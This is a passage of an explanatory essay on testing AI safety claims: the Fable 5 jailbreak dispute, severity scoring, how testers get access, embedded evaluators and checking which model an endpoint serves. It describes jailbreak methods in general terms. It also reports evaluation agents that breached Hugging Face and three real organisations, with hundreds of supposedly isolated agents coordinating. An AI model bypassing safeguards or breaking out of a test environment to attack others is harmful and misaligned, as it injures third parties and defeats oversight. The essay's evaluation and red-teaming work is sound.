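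Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. It calls this zone the safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests within the margin is therefore probably harmless. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be of this minor kind. It added that no leading developer could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to require a recall. The trade publication Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, agreed that the jailbreak was "minor" and the official response too strong, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

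The comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but it shows less about the technique. To learn whether the technique could reach the model's dangerous capabilities, a tester would have to try it on software with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

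The exploit demonstration in Amazon's report is also awkward for Anthropic. In July Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block, with exploit development among the high-risk activities to block. The list exempts tasks that other models can already do, but only for finding vulnerabilities, not for exploiting them. On a plain reading, then, the classifiers should have blocked the demonstration. Anthropic could answer that a short demonstration for an easy flaw hardly counts as exploit development. An outsider could have settled this in advance if the list had been published with the model.

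### What the government may have wanted

According to Anthropic, the directive cited national security but gave no specifics, and officials offered only verbal evidence. The government's reasoning therefore has to be partly reconstructed.

The strongest argument for suspension starts from the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. If the safeguards fail, the public has access to a system that its developer considers too dangerous to release openly. Techzine mentions a claim that the US National Security Agency had Mythos break into classified systems within hours. An outside team got past the safeguards within days of the launch, and officials could not know what a variation of its method might unlock. They could lift a suspension later, but nobody could undo an attack on a power grid. On this reasoning, the bypass lowered confidence in the safeguards as a whole,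 even though the first flaws were trivial.

If this was the concern, however, a classifier that blocks one technique does not resolve it, because the next variation may still work. CAISI's tests may have reassured officials more than the 99% figure did, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell what changed their minds. ITPro also notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that senior officials had clashed with the company in public, which makes it harder to infer a technical standard from the decision alone.

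### When any bypass counts as a failure

Other critics judged the safeguards without asking what the attacker gained by bypassing them. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that Fable 5 had guardrails to ensure that nobody could use it to create cyberattacks, and that the restriction "was bypassed within days".

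Anthropic had not promised complete protection at launch, so in one sense Schneier was judging a claim it never made. But he has a point about how such products reach the public, because people heard that Fable 5 was the safe version and few will have read the qualifications. Anthropic's wording was not always careful either. On 30 June it wrote that Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, provides "no such unique offensive capabilities", an absolute claim that one counterexample would refute.

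Whether a second alleged jailbreak succeeded depends on the definition of success. Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots in which Fable 5 appeared to give useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic told SecurityWeek this was not a true jailbreak, because Pliny had talked the model out of its conversational refusals, which is possible with almost every language model, but had not defeated the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

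Pliny seems to have counted any useful answer on a forbidden topic, while Anthropic counted only meaningful help with a serious attack. Anthropic's definition is closer to the harm that people worry about, but it is much harder for an outsider to apply, because they need an expert to decide what is meaningful. Anthropic made the claim and also decided whether the evidence against the claim counted.

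One commenter on Schneier's post objected that hardly anyone else has Pliny's tools and experience, so his success means little for ordinary users. That objection is reasonable if the threat model assumes a casual user, but much weaker if it assumes a skilled criminal or if Pliny's method spreads.

### How narrow is a narrow jailbreak?

Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three kinds. Minor ones stay mostly within the safety margin, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes universal jailbreaks as consistently defeating safeguards across a wide variety of harmful requests. Neither definition of a universal jailbreak specifies how many requests it must work on or how often it must succeed, so two honest testers could classify the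 same method differently.

Anthropic called Amazon's technique narrow because it consisted, in essence, of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It was narrow in the sense that it unlocked one type of task, but if it works on any software, it is broad in the number of targets it covers. An attacker who only needs help finding flaws would then have all the help they need.

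Anthropic treats narrow jailbreaks as less serious because they limit the attacker. Many attacks take several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them. This reasoning holds for a novice, who needs help throughout, but an expert may be stuck on only one step, and another attacker may combine several narrow jailbreaks. AI Frontiers argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are dangerous too. Whether "no universal jailbreak" is reassuring therefore depends on the attacker in the threat model.

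### A score for severity

Anthropic argued that the dispute had grown partly because the industry had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak is. On 30 June it proposed a score, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published a fuller draft in July. The score has four parts:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
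- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of expertise, the first in hacking and the second in prompting a language model. A jailbreak might produce work that impresses a professional hacker but require great prompting skill, or it might require little prompting skill but produce work that wouldn't impress a professional.

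The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor may then raise the result, for example if the developer cannot fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

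That last rule would probably decide the Amazon case. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the gain was zero, and it would not matter how many targets the technique worked on or how easily anyone could repeat it. The argument would then be about which models to compare and whether to test only the flaws that Amazon happened to find.

The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell just before then would have greatly helped an attacker, but finding it today adds nothing because every security scanner detects it.

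The baseline for Fable 5 changed within months. In late September 2026 CAISI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could automate exploits about as well as Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic later cited this finding when reporting its own tests, in which GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos did so in 56. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that gave attackers a large gain in June might therefore have given them a small one in October, even though Anthropic's safeguard would have failed in the same way.

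The score therefore works reasonably well for its intended purpose, which is to guide how urgently a developer should respond, but it is a poor measure of whether a safeguard works as advertised. A tester should record the bypass and the gain separately, because otherwise any vendor could excuse its failures by pointing to a competitor with weaker protection.

An older score treats other models in nearly the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that runs a bug-bounty programme for AI, calculates

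score = 10 × (0.25 V + 0.15 M + 0.3 R + 0.3 F),

where V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects for which the technique can be adapted and F the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, and works for two of three subjects with 80% quality, scores 6.95. If it affected one vendor and one model only, the score would fall to 5.05. A trick that defeats safeguards everywhere is more dangerous by this formula. In Anthropic's score the same fact can make each individual jailbreak look less serious, since the attacker could have gone elsewhere. Both are defensible, because 0DIN rates the technique and Anthropic rates what it adds to the risk from one product.

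According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft takes a third approach, judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. Those consequences depend heavily on what the model is connected to. A jailbroken chatbot with no access to anything may only produce unpleasant text, while the same model connected to a company's systems could do real damage.

### The score by December 2026

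In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework with almost the same four parts. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new framework.

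The Forum grades each part from zero to three. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. It then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain still has the most influence on the rating, and the baseline it is measured against still changes. A gain of three means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards.

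The new version gives a jailbreak the top grade for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two entirely unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Unlike the word "universal", this is a criterion an outsider can check. However, two categories is a low threshold, and a method could meet it while most of the safeguards still worked.

In early December the framework was still a draft, open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advised against relying on it in the meantime. Anthropic had already begun collecting reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, and El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) describes the company's own score as the way to measure their impact. The Spanish security blog welcomed the programme as a change of attitude,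 because OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT did not accept jailbreaks at the time.

### Two claims rewritten

The table restates Anthropic's two best-known claims about Fable 5 so that a test could contradict them. The numbers of testers, hours and tasks and the limits on blocked requests are illustrative.

| Part | "No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours" | "Over 99% blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No single method unlocks a wide range of blocked cyber tasks | The new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report |
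| Configuration and date | Fable 5 with default settings, on a named day after 1 July 2026 | The same |
| Threat model | 20 experienced testers with ordinary paid accounts and 100 hours each | An attacker who knows the technique and may reword it |
| Success | One method completes at least 8 of 10 tasks that the testers had not seen before | The reply identifies a real flaw in unfamiliar code or shows how to exploit it |
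| Gain | The results are nearly as good as those of Mythos 5 on the same tasks | The tester records whether named public models find the same flaw |
| Tolerated rate | None of the 20 testers succeeds | Fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, each in a new conversation |
| Cost to harmless users | At most 2 in 100 ordinary coding requests blocked | At most 1 more in 100 blocked than with the old classifier |

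Anthropic's first claim gives the total hours of testing but not how the testers divided them. For the 2025 test in which Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, Dark Reading also gives the number of people, about 183, which averages roughly 16 hours each. A jailbreak that takes one expert a month of full-time work might never appear in such a test, however large the total. The Fable 5 claim also omits how close the testers came to succeeding. They tested before the launch, so their hours do not apply directly to the classifier that Anthropic added afterwards.

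The claim also doesn't cover narrower jailbreaks, which can be much quicker to find. In the spring of 2026, before Fable 5 existed, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got usable help with planning an attack from every platform in under 12 hours. They tried only one scenario on each, so a model could fail this test and still have no universal jailbreak. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. A written claim would have settled this question about the gain before the test.

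Anthropic also said that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Testing such a claim requires running the same attacks on every model. The research organisation FAR.AI did this with four leading models in July 2026, for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. Other attacks might still work on the strongest two, but the difference between the models is informative because all four faced the same attacks.

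The second claim, "over 99%", covers only one technique. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the figure is based on, which determines how much confidence it deserves, or whether anyone tested reworded versions of the technique. If a tester sends the same request 1,000 times and the classifier blocks 995, an attacker who changes a few sentences may still get through every time.

It is also unclear what counted as a failure. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, though not enough to help an attacker. If those cases make up the remaining 1%, the figure understates how well the classifier did. A tester would need to read the replies to find out.

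Finally, Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. The rate matters because a developer can raise the share of blocked attacks by blocking more of everything. If programmers sent Fable 5 a million harmless requests a day and the new classifier flagged one more in every hundred, 10,000 more requests a day would go to the older model.

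## Getting access and staying independent of the vendor

Once a tester has written down a claim that a test could contradict, they need access to the system. They can buy the product, open an ordinary user account, rely on an official order, sign a contract with the vendor or work inside the vendor's company. Working under contract or inside the company usually lets the tester see more than buying the product does, but it also gives the vendor more ways to limit the test.

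| Way in | What a tester can measure | What the vendor can block |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the product | The product as sold, inside and out, for as long as the tester likes | Very little after the sale |
| Ordinary account | The deployed product with its safeguards on, from the outside | The account; the vendor also sees the tests and can change the product |
| Official order | Whatever the order covers, which can include source code | Little, unless it gets the order narrowed or overturned |
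| Contract | Unreleased versions, and sometimes each safeguard separately | Scope, timing and, under some contracts, publication |
| Embedded access | Training, internal use and monitoring, with help from staff | Which records and people the tester sees, and some of what they publish |

### Buying the product

Frigo and colleagues needed no permission from memory makers to test modules in their own laboratory. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues (2014) took the same approach in *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, with a machine that few people expected outsiders to own. They bought a Rapiscan Secure 1000 second-hand on eBay and tested it. The scanner uses weak X-rays to look for objects under clothing, and US airports used this type until 2013.

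The scanner worked reasonably well against a person who made no special effort to hide anything. But the researchers got knives, firearms and an inert substitute for plastic explosive past it by trying a hiding place, looking at the image and trying again. They concluded that the designers and the airport authorities had failed to think like an attacker. Their machine was older than the ones in airports, so some of the tricks might not have worked there.

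The closest equivalent in AI is a model that anyone can download. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists evaluations it has run in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It marks its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement", and its evaluations of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. A tester who downloads a model can attack it for months without the developer knowing. But the download doesn't include any classifiers the developer runs around its hosted version, so the results may not apply to the product most people use.

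### An ordinary account and its legal risks

Most leading models run only on the vendor's computers, so outsiders reach them through an account. An account is good for testing a claim about the public product, because the tester gets the same safeguards as everyone else. The GAO investigators who tested four chatbots in secret worked this way. But a tester with an account can't see which safeguard blocked a request, and the vendor can read the requests, fix whatever they reveal and close the account. Marcus and Southen's *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024) reports that the image company Midjourney repeatedly banned Southen, a film artist, while he was showing that its model reproduced frames from films.

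Vendors' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so an uninvited tester may break a contract with even one jailbreak. The tester also risks prosecution. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it was long unclear whether breaking a website's terms was enough to violate the Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to break websites' terms to look for discrimination would not violate it. A year later, the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

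A tester who only types into a chatbot is unlikely to go to prison. But the prosecutors' policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it covers only security research, which may not include testing for biased or abusive answers. The legal uncertainty alone can deter a university or small nonprofit that cannot afford a lawsuit.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit the company not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vouch for them or giving them an independent appeal. The obvious objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. The proposal handles this fairly well in the legal case, since a court can look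 at what the person did with the results, but less well for accounts, where the company has to decide during the attack.

In 2026 testers still depended mostly on companies' goodwill. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that they regulate developers but contain no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. One Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A developer could reasonably respond by blocking more security work, including honest research. Bug-bounty programmes such as Anthropic's for Fable 5 give testers permission, but the vendor decides which attacks the permission covers.

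### An official order

In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a review of electronic voting systems that the state had already certified. Laboratories paid by the manufacturers had tested the machines against federal standards. Counties could not use the machines without the state's approval, which Bowen could withdraw, so the manufacturers had a strong reason to cooperate.

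Teams from the University of California and elsewhere received machines, manuals and source code for systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Some researchers read the code while others attacked the machines. Within weeks they found serious security flaws in all three systems. In August Bowen withdrew approval of the systems and restored it only under stricter conditions.

The manufacturers objected that a real attacker would not have the source code and free use of a machine, and would face the safeguards of a real election. Matt Bishop, who led the attack teams, accepted part of this in his *Overview of Red Team Reports* (2007), acknowledging that his teams had tested the technology but not the procedures around it. The objection is less convincing about source code, which an election official or a manufacturer's employee might also have. The earlier laboratory tests also had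 official access and still missed the flaws, so access alone does not explain why the California teams found them. Those teams were also trying to break the machines, and they were not working for the manufacturers.

AI has no close equivalent. The US government could force Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but this differs from the power to make a developer hand over a model and its safeguards for testing. Laws on auditing are starting to appear. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) mentions an Illinois law that will require large developers to commission compliance audits from 2028.

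### A contract with the vendor

Government testers have mostly relied on agreements with vendors. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test models before and after release.

Testers with such access can find flaws that an ordinary user would probably miss. In 2025 CAISI staff got an early look at ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how the system was built. They later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. At first they thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker, but then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. According to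 OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

The vendor also controls the timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra and got four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to narrow its evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms.

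Some facts are also hard to check from outside. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks relied on OpenAI's assurances, for example that METR had not missed a technique that would improve the model's performance. OpenAI said that the final safeguards on a later model, GPT-5.5, blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that testers had verified, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test that final version.

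Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A vendor that sees them may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test useless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) proposes using cryptography and special hardware to let an evaluator run a private test on a private model. Until such tools are common, evaluators have to rely on contracts, and disagreements over how long a vendor keeps test data can stop a test.

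### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when vendors choose and pay their own testers comes from an experiment with Indian factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013).

The state of Gujarat required certain factories to have their pollution measured each year by a private auditor. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories in and around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and changed the rules for them over two years:

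- the researchers assigned an auditor at random, so the factory could not pick a lenient one;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The remaining factories stayed under the old system, where auditors' reports were mostly false. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59% according to repeat measurements. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories under these rules then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

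The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed to the improvement. It does show that auditors can report much more honestly when their income no longer depends on pleasing the company they audit.

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy in AI, for instance through a fee on developers that a public body distributes to evaluators, but it might achieve less. METR, for example, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though it receives free use of their models and early access to unreleased ones. According to NPR, METR disclosed that this encourages "a cordial relationship" with the companies. An evaluator in this position fears losing access more than losing a fee, so a central body would have to allocate access too.

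Random assignment is harder, because it assumes that one auditor can replace another. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and they specialise. Sending a biology group to test defences against hacking would make little sense. A regulator could still choose at random among qualified auditors, or at least take the choice away from the developer.

Repeat measurement may be the most useful idea for AI, but the results are harder to interpret than in chimney testing, where two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. If one team jailbreaks a model and another can't, the second team may be dishonest, less skilled or unlucky. The second team could avoid some of this confusion by rerunning the first team's recorded attacks before trying its own.

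There is also no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did. The more likely danger is that they accept a narrow question, a short deadline or a gap in the records because they want the company to invite them back. Paying them differently would not fix that unless someone other than the company also decided what they may examine.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". Anthropic soon announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture already had a deal to promote Anthropic's products to other companies, and NPR found that neither Anthropic nor Accenture addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

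On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five parts:

1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings, and the evaluators keep full editorial control.
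2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
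5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic would probably disqualify it under these conditions. The signatories include people from METR, Transluce and other organisations that could get this work, so they have an interest in more embedding. The conditions can still be reasonable, and several would restrict the evaluators as well as the companies.

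OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine the arguments behind such claims, test its safeguards with partial knowledge of how they work, measure dangerous capabilities and investigate serious incidents. Unlike the Forum, it described access as "proportionate" (in Punto Informatico's Italian summary, *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*) and limited by law, security and intellectual property. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

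Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from an organisation that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, also has the developer state what it believes about its model and the evaluator try to verify or refute it. This applies the previous section's approach to things a customer cannot observe, such as what happened during training. Its weakness is that the developer writes the claims and may leave out awkward ones, so an evaluator needs some freedom to look for problems that no claim mentions.

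### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo would place a team of six inside the company for four months to examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting human control;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it in internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

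METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and could set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would spend about six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour in its models. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would help monitor training. Its role sounds more like consultancy than an audit, because its main audience would be OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

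The terms on publication differ too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes many of them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI before it can publish anything it learned only from talking to an employee. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

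These terms are better than the ones HireVue imposed on its auditor. A reader of Apollo's reports should at least be able to see where something is missing. But the reader won't know whether the missing evidence was a trade secret or merely embarrassing, and will have to trust Apollo's judgement.

### Does embedding help or compromise the evaluator?

The case for embedding evaluators is that some dangers can't be detected from outside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, because such problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an outsider with an account can't check, such as whether monitoring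 covers every use of a model. Access does not always make evaluators uncritical. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how a recent outside report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research alarmed people in the field and led to calls for regulation.

Critics of the November agreements mostly wanted the outside organisations to be more deeply embedded in OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give an employee with a complaint good reason to stay silent.

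According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly over how they shared information with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation cannot be independent if the company has the final say on much of what it covers. It notes that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships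 over time.

Mother Jones's criticism is strong when applied to the four projects as a whole. They don't support a general finding that OpenAI is safe, because OpenAI agreed to each question in advance. The criticism is less persuasive about individual findings. If Apollo reports that training did reward subversion, that finding is valuable even though OpenAI decided what the team could access. A favourable report deserves more caution, because the evidence against it may be in records Apollo never saw.

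More access would not be enough on its own either. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days in total at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. They needed more time and people as well as more documents.

Personal ties are another source of bias and are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its people have close relationships with them. Apollo's published rules bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, which covers shareholdings but not friendships or the hope of a future job.

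Most of this access is unnecessary for testing a claim about the public product, such as "blocks 99% of attacks". A team with ordinary accounts and enough time can test such a claim without any agreement with the vendor. The Forum's letter likewise treats embedding as an addition to broader access for independent researchers. Independence would be most at risk if companies embedded a few chosen evaluators and then closed the accounts of all other evaluators.

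### Keeping the test from harming others

An independent tester is also responsible for what happens during the test, and in 2026 several tests caused real harm. In one, agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The halt was prudent, but it meant that nobody was taking those measurements for a time.

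Large companies with their own security staff ran these tests. A small outside team runs the same risk with fewer people watching and little legal protection. A vendor can authorise attacks on its own product, but even a generous safe harbour would not cover an agent under test that breaks into somebody else's server.

The safest arrangement is a closed network in which the tester owns every target and every password is fake. Before starting the agent, the tester should try to reach the internet from inside the network and confirm that the attempt fails, since a misconfigured firewall looks the same as a working one until something tests it. The monitoring should run on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, and a person should be able to stop the test at any time. If the product has to be online, as many hosted AI agents do, the tester can place the hidden instructions in their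 own email accounts and websites, so a successful attack exposes only invented data.

Isolation makes a test less realistic. An agent that finds only empty folders and obviously fake companies may recognise the test and behave differently from how it would at work. The tester can reduce this problem by filling the closed network with believable documents and services, though this takes more work than connecting to the real internet. Harmless substitutes help in other fields too. The scanner researchers could measure what they needed without real explosive, and someone testing a model's chemistry safeguards can often choose tasks that are similar enough to dangerous ones to trigger the safeguards, but whose answers would not help anyone build a weapon.

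## Checking that the system under test is the one people use

A tester with a precise claim, a working account and a well-isolated network can still get results that don't apply to the system customers use. The replies may come from a different system, such as an older or cheaper model. Or the system may be the right one but behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

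### How a tester ends up with the wrong model

Most tests of AI models use an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a model and receive text. An address that accepts these requests is called an endpoint. The tester names a model in the request, but nothing in the reply proves which model generated it.

Many endpoints belong to companies that run someone else's model, and such an endpoint may differ from the original. According to Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the company may have quantised the model (stored its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run), trained it further, added a hidden watermark to its output or made a mistake with its settings. Of the nine companies they tested, only two disclosed changes that could affect the output.

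A developer's own endpoint can also malfunction. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point, and that nobody detected them for weeks. Anyone who tested the model's safeguards in those weeks may have unknowingly tested a faulty version.

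Other sellers may deceive their customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the requests go. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers, often because the official service was expensive or unavailable in their country. The team tested 24 endpoints from three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's replies to crafted questions with the replies of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On one set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow endpoints.

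The harmfulness scores that Zhang and colleagues measured through shadow endpoints were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high. A tester who relied on such an endpoint could report a jailbreak that fails on the real product, or miss one that works. But a failed fingerprint check does not prove fraud. The team notes that an unstable service can also produce odd results, and treats a match with another model only as support for substitution.

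### What to record

Most of these mix-ups are much easier to untangle afterwards if the tester has kept the following for every request:

- the exact model identifier, with its version or date, both as requested and as returned;
- the date and time;
- the route (the developer's website, its API or a reseller) and the region;
- the settings, including any standing instructions, tools, length limits and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words;
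- every refusal, error and fallback, stored with the reply it belongs to.

Settings alone can greatly change a test result. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, runs its newest test with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the task. One is the same for every developer, and the other uses features the developer designed, for example to compress a long conversation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the common harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features on the same day. Both scores are correct, but readers need to know which harness produced each one to interpret it.

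### Comparing two endpoints

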